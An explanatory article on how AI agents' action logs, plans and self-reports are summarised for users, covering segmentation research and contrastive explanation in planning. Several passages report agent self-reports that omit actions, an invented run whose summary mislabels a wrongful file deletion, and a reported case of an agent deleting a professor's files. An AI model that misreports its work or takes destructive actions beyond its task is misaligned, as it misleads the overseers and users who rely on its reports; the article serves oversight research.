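# Choosing the level of detail at which AI agents describe their actions to users

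## What an agent records and what its user reads

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as opening files, running commands, clicking through web pages and sending messages. People give agents whole tasks, and one task can take dozens or even thousands of small actions. Few users will read a full list of them. They read something shorter, usually a running display while the agent works and a closing message when it stops. The display's designer has to choose its granularity, meaning how much activity each unit of description covers. A unit can cover a single click, a group of actions with a common purpose, or the whole task.

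In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use an agent that works through a web browser. They concluded that a list of steps detailed enough to expose errors is overwhelmingly long, while a summary of the general process can hide errors in how the agent carried it out.

### How an agent works through a task

The model only produces text, and a program called the harness or scaffold carries out the actions specified in that text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this directory". The harness executes any tool call, appends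 the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The model can make hundreds of tool calls before it produces a message without one, which ends the run and returns control to the user.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the developer documentation for the same cycle in Claude Code, gives a small example. A developer asks the model to fix some failing tests. The model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again. Then it writes, "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." This nine-word summary of five tool calls is fair, partly because there was little to leave out.

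### The plan, the log and the report

The level of detail matters more in longer runs. In an invented example, the folder run, a user tells an agent, "Tidy up the shared folder and email the final report." The agent makes 40 calls to look through the folder, sort the files into subfolders, remove duplicates, update the report and send it. At call 26 it deletes `survey (1).csv`, mistaking it for a copy of `survey.csv`. The agent had read only the first 20 lines of each file, which match, but a colleague had added 60 new responses further down in the deleted file.

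Claude deleted the current syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, while renumbering pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (November 2026). He recovered the files through Dropbox.

A run like this leaves three records. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared them across 5,851 coding sessions by real developers.

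The agent writes the stated plan, either in prose or through a task-list tool that some harnesses provide. Plans already come at more than one level of detail. Agents typically write the task list early, based on the user's request, and the prose plan after reading some code, when they describe the next few changes. In the 535 sessions that had both, the two matched poorly, with a mean overlap score of 0.275 (1 is a perfect match). Neither is evidence that the agent did what it planned, since on average agents never carried out 27.7% of their planned steps. Even so, several of the 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done.

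The harness writes the action log, recording each call as it happens, along with its arguments and result. The agent has no control over the wording, so the log is the record to check the other two against.

The agent writes the self-report, its closing message about what it did and achieved. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the median run had 59 actions and the median self-report had four claims, so most actions go unmentioned. Some of that is unavoidable, since a report that covered everything would be as long as the log. On long runs, the model may also be working from a condensed version of its early calls when it writes the report. A model can take in only so much text at once, so Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a certain length, as Bolin explains.

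Users usually see a mixture of planned steps, descriptions of actions and the reasons for them, summaries of groups of actions, citations, and screenshots, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call a trace. Even a detailed trace can be wrong. In their study, one participant who was ordering a pizza through the agent believed the on-screen text, which listed three items as added to the cart, although the cart in the browser held two.

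### What one log entry contains

In the format that Codex uses, the wrong deletion in the folder run would look roughly like this:

```
{"type": "function_call",
 "name": "shell",
 "arguments": {"command": "rm 'data/survey (1).csv'",
               "workdir": "/shared/project"},
 "call_id": "call_26"}

{"type": "function_call_output",
 "call_id": "call_26",
 "output": ""}
```

The first half is the request, which specifies the tool, its arguments and the directory. The second half is the result, and the shared identifier links the two. The output is empty because `rm`, the standard command for deleting a file, prints nothing when it succeeds, so the result of the most damaging action in the run is the easiest to overlook in the log.

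The entry doesn't explain why the agent deleted the file. Codex stores a reasoning item alongside its calls, but in Bolin's example the item consists of a short summary and a block of encrypted text, so the user can read only the summary.

Vispute and Kadam (2026) argue in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* that, in general, the reason for an agent's calls cannot be worked out from the calls themselves. They give a convincing example in which an agent is diagnosing a database that clients cannot reach. In one run, it checks the listener, the process that accepts incoming connections, because it is working through every layer of the system from the top down. In another, it checks the listener because it noticed a telltale code in the error message. The calls and their results are identical in both runs.

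Vispute and Kadam propose that the agent write down its intent, what it observed and what it inferred at every step, while it works. This gives a reader something to search, but the agent is still describing itself, and they concede that it may be composing a plausible story after the fact. They therefore add a separate log, captured outside the agent's control. This log shows what the agent did, though not why. It can catch errors like that of an agent that reported a search in the Montreal region when the call it had sent named Ashburn.

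"Why" can refer to an agent's permission as well as its motive, and the two are easy to confuse. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a tool history may show that a message was sent without showing which user request authorized the recipient, and that a record of every edit may not show why a shared file was in scope. Call 40 of the folder run has this gap. The entry records the address the report was sent to, but the user's instruction named no recipient, and nothing in the entry connects the address to the instruction.

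### The same run at three lengths

Here is part of the folder run as simplified log lines:

```
18  read    data/budget.xlsx         whole file
19  read    data/budget (1).xlsx     whole file
20  delete  data/budget (1).xlsx
...
24  read    data/survey.csv          lines 1–20
25  read    data/survey (1).csv      lines 1–20
26  delete  data/survey (1).csv
27  read    notes/meeting.docx       whole file
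```

A careful reader could catch the mistake from this log. The agent read both files in full before the deletion at call 20, which was correct, but only the first 20 lines of each before the deletion at call 26. The difference is easy to miss because the two deletions look alike and sit among 38 other calls, 22 of which are reads. The sixty lost responses don't appear in the log, because the agent didn't read past line 20 before the second deletion. A reader can therefore learn from the log that the agent failed to check, but would need the file itself to learn that it was different.

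Described as five steps, the run fits on a small card:

1. Looked through the folder (calls 1–8: eight reads)
2. Sorted files into subfolders (calls 9–17: nine moves)
3. Removed duplicates (calls 18–30: nine reads, two deletions, two renames)
4. Updated the report (calls 31–37: three reads, two edits, two renames)
5. Sent the report (calls 38–40: two reads, one email)

These are intent-level steps, runs of consecutive actions that serve one recognizable purpose. They make the run understandable, and anyone worried about lost files now has 13 calls to search instead of 40. The counts in brackets, which many displays would omit, also help. But the label of step 3 is misleading. A step named for its purpose describes what the agent was trying to do, which here was to remove duplicates. The label therefore states the agent's mistaken belief as fact, and a user who trusts it has no reason to check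 the calls in that step.

A one-sentence summary of the run might be "I tidied the shared folder, removed duplicates and emailed the final report." The user learns from this that some files are gone, but not how many or which, and the word "duplicates" is wrong for one of them. A slightly shorter summary, "I tidied the shared folder and emailed the final report", contains nothing false but omits the deletion, which was the action that mattered. It isn't obvious which summary is worse, though the false one at least gives a suspicious reader something to ask about.

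### Granularity, selection and arrangement

A designer choosing among these versions makes at least three separate decisions: how finely to describe the agent's actions, what to include, and how to arrange it. People often discuss level of detail as if the versions differed only in length.

The length of a description depends as much on which actions it includes as on how finely it describes them. If a display shows only calls that delete or send something, each in full detail, the folder run takes three lines, two for deletions with file names and one for an email with its address. That is finer-grained than the five-step version but shorter, and the wrong deletion is now one of three lines. The drawback is that somebody has to decide in advance which calls to show. This rule omits both edits to the report and the nine moves, any of which might have broken a colleague's links.

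The same log entries can be arranged in different ways. A log usually lists them in order of time. Grouping them by file would put the whole history of `survey (1).csv` in one place, showing that the agent sorted it into the `data` folder, read it as far as line 20, and deleted it. Entries can also be arranged by dependence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for recording agent runs, contrasts the chronological log, which shows what happened, with the execution graph, which shows what depended on what. A graph of the folder run would show that call 26 depended on calls 24 and 25, making it easy to see how little evidence there was for the deletion. However, the log supplies only the order of the calls. Unless the agent or the harness recorded the dependence at the time, someone has to infer it, and the inference can be wrong for the reasons that Vispute and Kadam give.

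### What the user is trying to find out

The right choice in each case depends on what the reader wants. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers oversee agents in four ways: setting limits beforehand, drafting the plan with the agent, monitoring the agent as it works, and reviewing the output afterwards. The purposes that matter most for describing actions are following a run live, approving an action, checking a result, and reconstructing events later.

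Someone who follows a run live mostly needs to know what the agent is doing now and whether it is stuck. Step-level descriptions suit this, while a line for every file read would scroll past too fast to be useful. Anthropic lets developers who build on its loop choose whether to pass on only the final result, an update at each turn, or a continuous stream of partial output. The developers in the interviews rarely watched runs live, and when they caught a problem mid-run, it was often from a crude sign such as an unusually long running time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the developers had split the work into small, quick tasks. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company and all were regular users of agents, so people who hand over an afternoon's work at once may not share their habits.

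A user approving an action must decide about one call before it happens, so a summary of the run so far is little help. Almost anyone would have approved "Remove duplicates?", but they might not have approved "Delete `survey (1).csv`, after comparing its first 20 lines with `survey.csv`?" Shi and DiFranzo argue that an approval request should state the proposed change, the records it affects and whatever remains uncertain, and should come immediately before the step that is hard to reverse. They also warn that asking at every click defeats the point of delegating.

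The interviewed developers discussed post hoc review more than any other form of oversight, and much of it consisted of reading the changed code and running tests. This works well for things the agent made or altered, but it works badly for the folder run, because a deleted file leaves nothing to look at. A user who checks only the outcome will see a tidy folder and the report, and will be satisfied until somebody needs the missing responses.

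By then the reader is trying to reconstruct what happened, perhaps weeks later, and the full log matters most. The useful unit is again the single call, now with its time, its arguments and the permission behind it, and it is more useful to arrange the calls by file than by step. The reader may also be someone else, such as the colleague who added the sixty responses, who never gave the agent an instruction and may never have seen its interface. Shi and DiFranzo observe that someone in this position may need only the one action that affected them, the authority claimed for it, the organization responsible and a way to get it corrected, whereas a developer investigating the fault needs the detailed history. They propose separate views for separate readers, each tied to the same identifier in the same underlying record, so that both the colleague's one-line view and the developer's forty-line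 view can be traced to call 26.

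## Grouping low-level actions into meaningful steps

Anyone who has read all 40 calls of the folder run can divide it into five steps, but a display has to produce such steps for runs that nobody has read. The software may divide the log in the wrong place, or divide it correctly but give a step the wrong name. Most of the research is about where to divide the log.

### How people divide activity into events

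In 1973, the psychologist Newtson published a procedure for finding the boundaries between meaningful steps. People watch a film of someone doing something ordinary and press a button whenever one meaningful unit of activity ends and another begins. The experimenter asks them to mark either the smallest units that seem natural (fine units) or the largest (coarse units), but lets them decide what the units are.

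Zacks and Tversky (1997), in *What's Happening?*, had 32 students divide four films into both coarse and fine units. The coarse boundaries fell an average of 2.5 seconds from the nearest fine one, compared with 5.3 seconds expected by chance, so the students seem to have built their large units out of whole small ones. An expandable list of steps relies on readers grouping actions in the same way. The fit was closer for familiar activities (making a bed, doing the dishes) than for unfamiliar ones (assembling a saxophone, fertilizing houseplants), although the difference fell just short of significance on one of the two measures. If this carries over to software, someone who has never used a terminal will see less structure in a list of shell commands than the developer who designed the display.

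People agree only moderately about where the boundaries are. In *Age differences in the perception of hierarchical structure in events*, Kurby and Zacks (2010) divided films into one-second intervals and correlated each viewer's button presses with the share of all viewers who pressed in each interval. They rescaled the result so that 1 was the best possible score for someone who pressed that many times and 0 was the worst. Adults with an average age of 19 scored 0.67 for fine units and 0.59 for coarse ones, while those with an average age of 77 scored 0.61 and 0.50. Random pressing would score above 0 on this scale, so the scores make agreement look stronger than it is. Both groups agreed less on the coarse units, which are the ones a short display needs.

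Scores were similar for animated maps, which are closer to what appears on a screen. In *Dynamic data visualizations as events*, viewers scored 0.64 and 0.61 in two versions of the task, which was above chance. The number of boundaries they marked varied far more, with an average of 11 per map and a standard deviation of nearly 10. There seems to be no natural number of steps, but some boundaries are better candidates than others. In *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts*, a separate group gave higher strength ratings to the boundaries that more viewers of a film had marked. A display that has to merge steps could start by removing the weak boundaries.

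Activities can also be classified by kind. *Event structure in perception and conception* (Zacks and Tversky, 2001) distinguishes hierarchies of parts from hierarchies of categories. Deleting `survey (1).csv` was part of the agent's attempt to remove duplicates, and it was also a kind of file deletion. A designer can therefore shorten the entry to "removed duplicates" or "deleted a file". "Deleted a file" tells the user less about the purpose, but it remains true even if the file was not a duplicate.

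### Segmenting logs of office work

Companies have a similar problem with records of their employees' work. In robotic process automation, software learns from recordings of people how to repeat a clerical routine, such as copying customer details from a spreadsheet into a web form. Each recording is a user-interface log, a time-stamped list of clicks, keystrokes and copy-and-paste operations. It may cover a whole working day without marking where one execution of the routine ends and the next begins. The software first removes noise, such as a value that someone typed and immediately overwrote. It then looks for boundaries, and an analyst or a program labels the segments. This produces separate executions that developers can compare and turn into a script.

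Finding the boundaries between routines usually depends on repetition. Leno, Dumas and colleagues turn the log into a graph showing which action follows which, and look for the points where the graph loops back to the start of a routine. Agostinelli, Marrella and colleagues have worked on the harder case where a user switches between routines, so the actions of different routines are mixed together.

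Process mining, which reconstructs how an organization works from the events its computer systems record, has related techniques called event abstraction. These techniques turn low-level events, such as database updates, into activities a manager would recognize, such as "approve claim". Some learn from labelled examples, and others cluster events that tend to occur together. Van Zelst and colleagues have surveyed these techniques.

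An agent's log often contains too little repetition to mine. The folder run happens once, and the closest thing to a routine in it, comparing two files and deleting one, occurs twice. Mining for repetition therefore suits a company whose agent processes similar invoices every day better than someone who gives an agent a new task each time. However, unlike a record of an office worker's clicks, an agent's log comes with the user's request and sometimes the agent's reasoning.

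### Grouping by fixed rules

A program can also group actions without any repetition, using rules about what a boundary usually looks like. Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026), in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, do this with recordings of a person demonstrating a task for an agent to follow later. Their program uses three kinds of evidence:

- **Navigation.** A click in a new region of the interface, or a move to a new page, suggests a new step.
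- **Action type.** So does a change from one kind of action to another, such as from navigating to entering data.
- **Keystroke clusters.** Consecutive keystrokes that form one operation, such as searching a menu, stay together.

One of their examples is a request to make a slide's title bold and set its font size to 36 points. The recording has seven actions, which become three steps:

| Actions | Step |
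|---|---|
| 1. Click the title box; 2. Press Ctrl+A | Select title element |
| 3. Press Ctrl+B | Apply bold formatting |
| 4. Click the font size menu; 5. Press Ctrl+A; 6. Type "36"; 7. Press Enter | Set font size |

The navigation rule puts a boundary before action 4 because the click is in a different part of the interface. Actions 5 to 7 form a keystroke cluster, so the program doesn't split them whenever the type of action changes. The boundary between actions 2 and 3 is harder to explain because both are keyboard shortcuts in the same text box. The program can separate them only if it has a record that Ctrl+A selects text and Ctrl+B formats it. Rules like these depend on knowledge of each application, which somebody has to supply.

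The advantage is that the same log always produces the same steps, with very little computation. In the folder run, the simplest version would cut the log at every change of action type. It would correctly find the boundaries after call 8, where the agent switches from reads to moves, and after call 17, where it switches back to reads. But it would also cut between calls 25 and 26, separating the wrong deletion from the two partial reads on which the agent based it.

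### Grouping with a language model

A language model can group actions by their meaning as well as their form. *Reusing Past Repairs Through Hierarchical Trajectory Abstraction for Coding Agents* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes STAIR, a system that does this for records of agents fixing software bugs. STAIR first divides each record into three stages: locating the fault, planning the repair, and carrying it out with checks. It then builds a hierarchy within each stage from the bottom up.

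The model is first prompted to divide the list of logged actions, L₀, into groups C₁, …, Cₘ and to give the start, end and purpose of each. Each group must be an unbroken run of actions, and every action must belong to exactly one group. The model is then prompted to condense each group into a single entry. These entries form a new list, L₁. Both prompts are repeated on L₁ and on each new list that results, until no more than two entries remain.

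The instructions depend on the level of abstraction. At the low level, the model groups actions by concrete sub-goal and may name particular files or functions. At the medium level, it groups them by investigation strategy, and at the high level by general problem-solving principle. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, an agent removes an "Add" button, discovers that users can still add items, and traces this to a hidden shortcut. The medium-level entry is advice that the backend should also reject a feature blocked in the interface. The high-level entry is a principle about enforcing a restriction at every layer of a system.

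In the folder run, the first pass might produce the same five steps as before. A second pass could merge the first three into "Tidied the folder" (calls 1–30) and the last two into "Updated and sent the report" (calls 31–40), which matches the two halves of the user's request. Because the ranges must be consecutive and have no gaps, an ordinary program can check that no call is missing from the hierarchy, even if a label fails to mention it. However, later passes only combine existing groups, so a call that the first pass puts in the wrong step will stay with that step at every higher level.

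STAIR's higher-level entries would be of little use to the folder's owner because they leave out project details so that an agent can apply them to other bugs. The equivalent for call 26 would be "compare whole files before deleting one", which is good advice but doesn't describe what happened. In the 2001 review's terms, the entries move from parts to categories as they get shorter. A display for users could use the same grouping procedure, but the prompt for the labels would need to be changed to keep the names of the affected files.

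Other systems use different procedures. *Subgoal-aware Memory Graph for GUI Agent* (Luo, Beechey and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the full sequence of actions from a phone task and asks for all the boundaries in one pass. It keeps only the first and last screenshot of each segment, which could lose a message the agent sent in between. *DENSE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has a model take actions from the front of a queue until it has a run that serves one objective, then put a summary of that run in the queue for the next level. It summarizes completed subtasks briefly and unfinished ones in more detail. That makes sense for an agent about to retry the task, but a user would get very little detail about the wrong deletion, because the agent completed it without difficulty.

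Researchers built all four of these systems to give agents reusable experience, and judged them by whether the agents then did better. Xing and colleagues tested their agent on 43 vaguely worded tasks in Google Slides. It succeeded on 76.7% with no demonstration, 86.0% with a flat list of actions and 90.7% with grouped steps. The last two results differ by two tasks. Luo and colleagues tested their agent on only 13 tasks. It succeeded in 34.2% of attempts without a memory, 36.8% with a memory organized by whole task, 38.5% with one organized by single action and 45.3% with one organized by subgoal.

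These results suggest that an intermediate level of detail is useful to a language model, but they are weak evidence about people. An agent can succeed with a grouping that preserves the usual way of doing something, whereas a user checking a run is often looking for the one unusual action. Neither Xing and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues measured how closely their step boundaries matched the ones people would draw.

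### How well agent runs divide into steps

The best evidence that people can divide agents' runs consistently comes from computer-use agents, which operate a browser or desktop by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Grouping matters a great deal for these agents because a single log entry may record only a double click at coordinates 0.254, 0.104. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people annotate each action in runs on 305 desktop tasks. A language model first broke each task into subgoals, such as "Add an agenda slide", and people corrected the list. Annotators then marked which subgoal each action was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the action advanced or completed it. Each task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours.

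The runs averaged 55.1 actions and the tasks averaged 9.2 subgoals, or about six actions per subgoal. Annotators assigned 98.3% of actions to a single subgoal. When a second person independently labelled the same run, the two agreed almost perfectly on which subgoals the actions targeted, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.987 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

This is encouraging for intent-level steps, but the study's design made high figures likely. Wang and colleagues skipped tasks whose subgoals didn't have to be done in order, and told annotators to choose only the previous action's subgoal or the one directly after it. The data therefore couldn't show an agent returning to an earlier subgoal or alternating between two. The annotators also had a list of subgoals to choose from, while the film viewers had to invent their own units. The two sets of results may mean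 that people find it easy to place actions in an agreed list of steps but harder to agree on the list.

Language models are good at the same placement task. Given the list and the whole run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 97.0 out of 100 for identifying the target of each action, against 98.4 for people. The much cheaper GPT-5.6-Luna scored 97.7, and its whole evaluation cost about $15. The models were far worse at judging whether an action made progress, with Sol scoring 74.7 and Luna 52.8, against 94.1 for people. A display built on such a model could reliably show which step the agent is on but be unreliable about whether the agent is making progress.

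A step should also show how many actions it contains, because without a count, a long stretch with no progress would look like any other step once collapsed into one line. In the annotations, completed subgoals took an average of 6.2 actions, while attempted subgoals that the agent could not have achieved took 18.8. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 spent 59 actions without making any progress on its subgoal.

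### Scoring the boundaries

A developer can test a grouping method by comparing its boundaries with those that people drew. In the folder run, the true boundaries fall after calls 8, 17, 30 and 37. Suppose a method predicts boundaries after calls 8, 18 and 30.

| True boundary | Predicted boundary | Exact match | Match within one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | yes | yes |
| 17 | 18 | no | yes |
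| 30 | 30 | yes | yes |
| 37 | none | no | no |

Precision is the share of predicted boundaries that are correct, here 2 out of 3. Recall is the share of true boundaries that the method found, here 2 out of 4. The usual way to combine them is the F1 score, which is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of predicted and true boundaries, here 4/7, or 0.57. If predicted boundaries can be off by one call, there are three matches and the score rises to 6/7, or 0.86.

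Some tolerance is reasonable, since people also disagree about boundaries, but one call is generous in a log this short. The run has 39 possible boundary positions, and 12 of them are within one call of a true boundary, so a random guess would count as correct 31% of the time.

A third scoring method gives the same prediction an even higher score. If each predicted group is matched to the step it overlaps most, 36 of the 40 calls (90%) are in the right place, because most calls are far from a boundary. Wang and colleagues used this kind of scoring for identifying targets, which is one reason their scores are so high. Those scores aren't directly comparable with a boundary F1.

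All three scores also weight every error equally. The misplaced boundary puts call 18, the reading of `budget.xlsx`, in the sorting step. A user who opened the next step would see the agent read `budget (1).xlsx` and delete it, apparently without looking at the original. The missed boundary is probably worse, because it merges the email with the edits to the report. If the label for calls 31 to 40 is "Updated the report", users won't see from it that the agent sent an email, the only action that reached anyone outside the folder.

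### Naming a correctly grouped step

Suppose instead that the method finds all four boundaries and scores a perfect 1. Calls 18 to 30 are now correctly grouped together, but they can still have the false label "Removed duplicates", because the score measures only the boundaries.

Labelling actions usually involves inferring their purpose, and people don't always infer the same one. *Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which people's descriptions of a user's intent matched for only 80% of web sessions and 76% of phone sessions.

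In Cohen and colleagues' method, one model summarizes each interaction separately, and a second model infers the overall intent from the summaries. The first model kept adding guesses about what the user wanted. Telling it to be concise made it drop important details, so they gave it a separate field for speculation and deleted the contents before the next stage. The second model invented details because the intent statements in its training examples contained facts that were missing from the summaries, so it had learned to fill gaps. They removed the unsupported facts from the training examples.

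Both measures would help with labels for agents' steps, but a step's purpose can still differ from its result. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, the task is to delete all emails from a certain sender, but there are none. A label based on the goal would describe a deletion that never happened, while one based on the actions would describe a search.

Luo and colleagues' format can keep the two separate. Each segment has fields for the intent, the observed effect, the behavior and whether the attempt succeeded, which can be marked "uncertain". For calls 18 to 30, the intent would be to remove duplicates, the effect would be two files deleted and two renamed, and success should be marked "uncertain" because the agent had read only part of the survey files. An accurate label based on all these fields could be "Deleted two files that looked like duplicates", which is five words longer than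 the original.

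## Fitting an explanation of a plan to what the listener knows

The label "Deleted two files that looked like duplicates" gives every reader the same information. Someone who expected the agent to do something else may need to know more, and how much more depends on what they already know. In automated planning, software works out a sequence of actions from an explicit model of the task. Researchers in this field have written programs that search for the smallest addition to the listener's knowledge that shows why the expected plan would have failed. Most of this research concerns robots.

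### A small planning model

A classical planning model consists of facts that can be true or false, a set of actions, an initial state and a goal. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. If action *a* has preconditions pre(*a*), makes the facts add(*a*) true and makes the facts del(*a*) false, then taking it in state *s* produces the state

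(*s* ∪ add(*a*)) \ del(*a*), provided that pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*.

A plan works if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal is true at the end.

Suppose a hospital robot has to take a parcel from the storeroom to the lab. Its model has five actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from storeroom to lab | at storeroom, charged | at lab | at storeroom, charged |
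| Drive from storeroom to dock | at storeroom | at dock | at storeroom |
| Charge | at dock, dock powered | charged | |
| Drive from dock to lab | at dock, charged | at lab | at dock, charged |
| Hand over parcel | at lab | delivered | |

At the start, "at storeroom" and "dock powered" are true, and "charged" is false because the battery is low. The goal is "delivered". The robot drives to the dock, charges, drives to the lab and hands over the parcel. A technician who has been waiting in the lab asks why the robot didn't take the direct route.

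### Removing facts

The question makes sense if the technician's picture of the task leaves out the battery. In *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021) represent such a picture as an abstraction of the robot's model. They make the abstraction by deleting chosen facts from every precondition and effect, the initial state and the goal. Without "charged", the direct drive to the lab has only one precondition, that the robot is in the storeroom.

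Deleting facts in this way can only make a task look easier. Every plan that works in the full model still works in the abstraction, which has fewer conditions to meet, but some plans that really fail now seem to work. The direct route is one of them:

| Step | Technician's model, without "charged" | Same model with "charged" added |
|---|---|---|
| Start | at storeroom | at storeroom, not charged |
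| Drive from storeroom to lab | works, robot is at lab | fails, battery not charged |
| Hand over parcel | works, parcel delivered | never happens |

Researchers use the term "foil" for an alternative that the user expected. Here the foil fails once the technician's model includes the condition "charged", so the explanation consists of that condition and its role in the task. The robot needs a charged battery to drive to the lab, its battery is low, and it can charge at the dock.

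The technician might also be unaware that the dock needs power. With two facts that a user may or may not know, there are four possible models:

```
            neither fact
           /            \
  "charged" only    "dock powered" only
           \            /
             both facts
```

Each line going down adds one fact, and the robot's own model is at the bottom. This arrangement is a lattice. With *n* optional facts, it can contain up to 2ⁿ models, so examining them all is impractical when *n* is large.

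### When the robot doesn't know what the user knows

The robot doesn't know which of the four models the technician has, but the question rules out two of them. The direct route fails in both models that contain "charged", so someone using either of them wouldn't have suggested it. Adding "charged" to either of the other two makes the route fail, so the same explanation works for both.

Sreedharan and colleagues' general method works the same way. The program finds the most abstract models in which the user's foils work, then looks for the least burdensome set of facts that makes all the foils fail in those models. It can ignore the more detailed models because an explanation that works for an abstract model also works for any more detailed one. The extra facts only add conditions, which can't make a failing plan work. This result requires the user's model to be an abstraction of the robot's,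 and the lattice to allow any missing fact to be added at any point.

For specific foils, the result also holds in the other direction, under stricter conditions. The abstractions must come from simple deletion, as above, and the foil must work in the more detailed model before the explanation. A foil then fails because of some individual fact that the plan needs and doesn't have, whatever else the model contains. The shortest explanation for the most abstract models is therefore also the shortest for the actual user, so not knowing the user's model doesn't make the explanation any longer.

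A foil can also show how expert the user is. In the paper's main example, a Mars rover returns to its lander to recharge before it samples a rock, because sampling requires a battery level above 75%. Someone who asks why it didn't go straight to the rock needs to know about the battery requirement. An engineer might ask why it didn't go straight there and recharge from its solar cells. That question already accounts for the battery requirement, so the useful answer is that the solar panels aren't activated.

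Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) demonstrated an earlier version on a physical robot in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*. The robot was putting away groceries and needed a person's help to place a jar of sugar on a high shelf. A novice who asked why the robot didn't finish the job itself was told that it couldn't reach. An expert who suggested a particular grip was told that holding the jar low down would cause a collision with the table. Both answers describe the same obstacle at different levels of detail, and the wording of the question determined which one the user got.

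### Keeping the explanation short

One fact missing from the user's model is enough to refute a single foil, an alternative plan that the user suggests. When the user suggests several foils, each fact may rule out some of them, and the program has to rule out all of them with the smallest explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues measure size by the number of separate changes to the user's model, so a fact that appears in many actions adds more than one that appears in a single action. Deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every large case.

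They therefore also use a greedy method, which repeatedly picks the fact that takes the fewest changes per remaining foil it rules out. Suppose fact A takes six changes and rules out all three of a user's foils, while fact B takes one change and rules out one. The greedy method picks B first because B takes one change per foil and A takes two. It then has to add A to rule out the other two foils, for a total of seven changes, when A alone would have taken six.

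The paper states that the greedy cost is at most ln *k* times the lowest possible cost, where *k* is the largest number of foils that any one fact rules out. This can't be exactly right, because the limit would be zero when *k* is 1. The standard limit for this kind of greedy search replaces ln *k* with 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*, which is about 2.1 when *k* is 4.

In practice the greedy method came much closer than that. Sreedharan and colleagues tested it on 30 problems from each of five planning benchmarks, treating a random half of the kinds of fact in each as optional. These are the averages for four foils:

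| Benchmark | Changes if the user is told everything | Cheapest explanation | Greedy explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 90.7 | 17.2 (25.0 s) | 18.5 (10.3 s) |
| Rover | 192.8 | 10.9 (203.8 s) | 11.4 (49.3 s) |
| Satellite | 62.7 | 43.3 (18.7 s) | 43.9 (5.9 s) |
| Woodworking | 154.0 | 28.6 (24.7 s) | 30.4 (12.1 s) |
| Sokoban | 220.7 | 136.4 (8.8 s) | 141.9 (5.2 s) |

With only one foil, the greedy method's preparatory work can take more time than it saves. In the Rover domain, the greedy method took 19.2 seconds, compared with 7.9 seconds for the exhaustive search.

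The Sokoban figures show a limit of the whole approach. The minimal explanation involved only about two kinds of fact, but those facts occur throughout the model, so describing every use of them took 136 changes, more than anyone would read. A display would have to show only the uses that affect the user's foil, in this case the precondition that failed.

The same framework covers foils that would have worked but cost more, such as a longer route. Adding facts can raise a plan's apparent cost but never lower it, so an explanation for an abstract model still works for a more detailed one. However, the greedy method does not apply to these foils.

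### When no plan would have worked

Suppose the dock has lost power. The robot can't charge, so it has no way to deliver the parcel, and the technician asks why not. Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) deal with questions like this in *Why Couldn't You do that?*

A technician who knows neither fact needs to be told both. If the explanation mentions only the battery, the technician would see no reason why the robot couldn't charge at the dock, and if it mentions only the dock, the technician would see no reason why the robot needed to charge.

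The method first finds the most abstract level at which the problem has no solution. A user may still not see why every plan fails there, so the method looks for a subgoal that can explain the failure. It moves up to a slightly more abstract model in which plans still exist and extracts the subgoals that all of those plans must achieve. Then it returns to the original level and finds the first of these subgoals that the robot can't reach.

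In the hospital example, a model that tracks whether the battery is charged but not whether the dock has power still has a solution. Every plan in that model must get the robot to the dock, charge the battery, reach the lab and deliver the parcel. Once the model includes the dock's lack of power, the robot can reach the dock but can't charge there. The explanation is that the robot needs a charged battery to reach the lab, and the dock has no power to charge it.

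As before, an explanation that works for an abstract model also works for a more detailed one, provided that the user's model belongs to the lattice and each abstraction preserves every plan that works in the more detailed model. But an explanation that works for a detailed model may no longer work for a more abstract one. An engineer who already knows about the battery needs to be told only about the dock, but that answer would leave the technician puzzled. This happens because the absence of any plan can depend on several facts together, whereas each specific foil fails because of an individual fact. If a system has no information about who is asking, it should therefore give the explanation that its least informed possible user would need, even though experts will be told some things they already know.

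Users can also restrict the kind of plan they want, for example by asking why the robot can't deliver the parcel without visiting the dock. The program adds the restriction to the model and treats the result as another problem with no solution. In tests on five benchmarks, the average time to produce an explanation ranged from 0.8 to 365 seconds when the user's model was unknown and from 0.5 to 339 seconds when it was known. The explanations had equal cost in both conditions on four of the benchmarks and nearly equal cost on the fifth.

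### Studies with people

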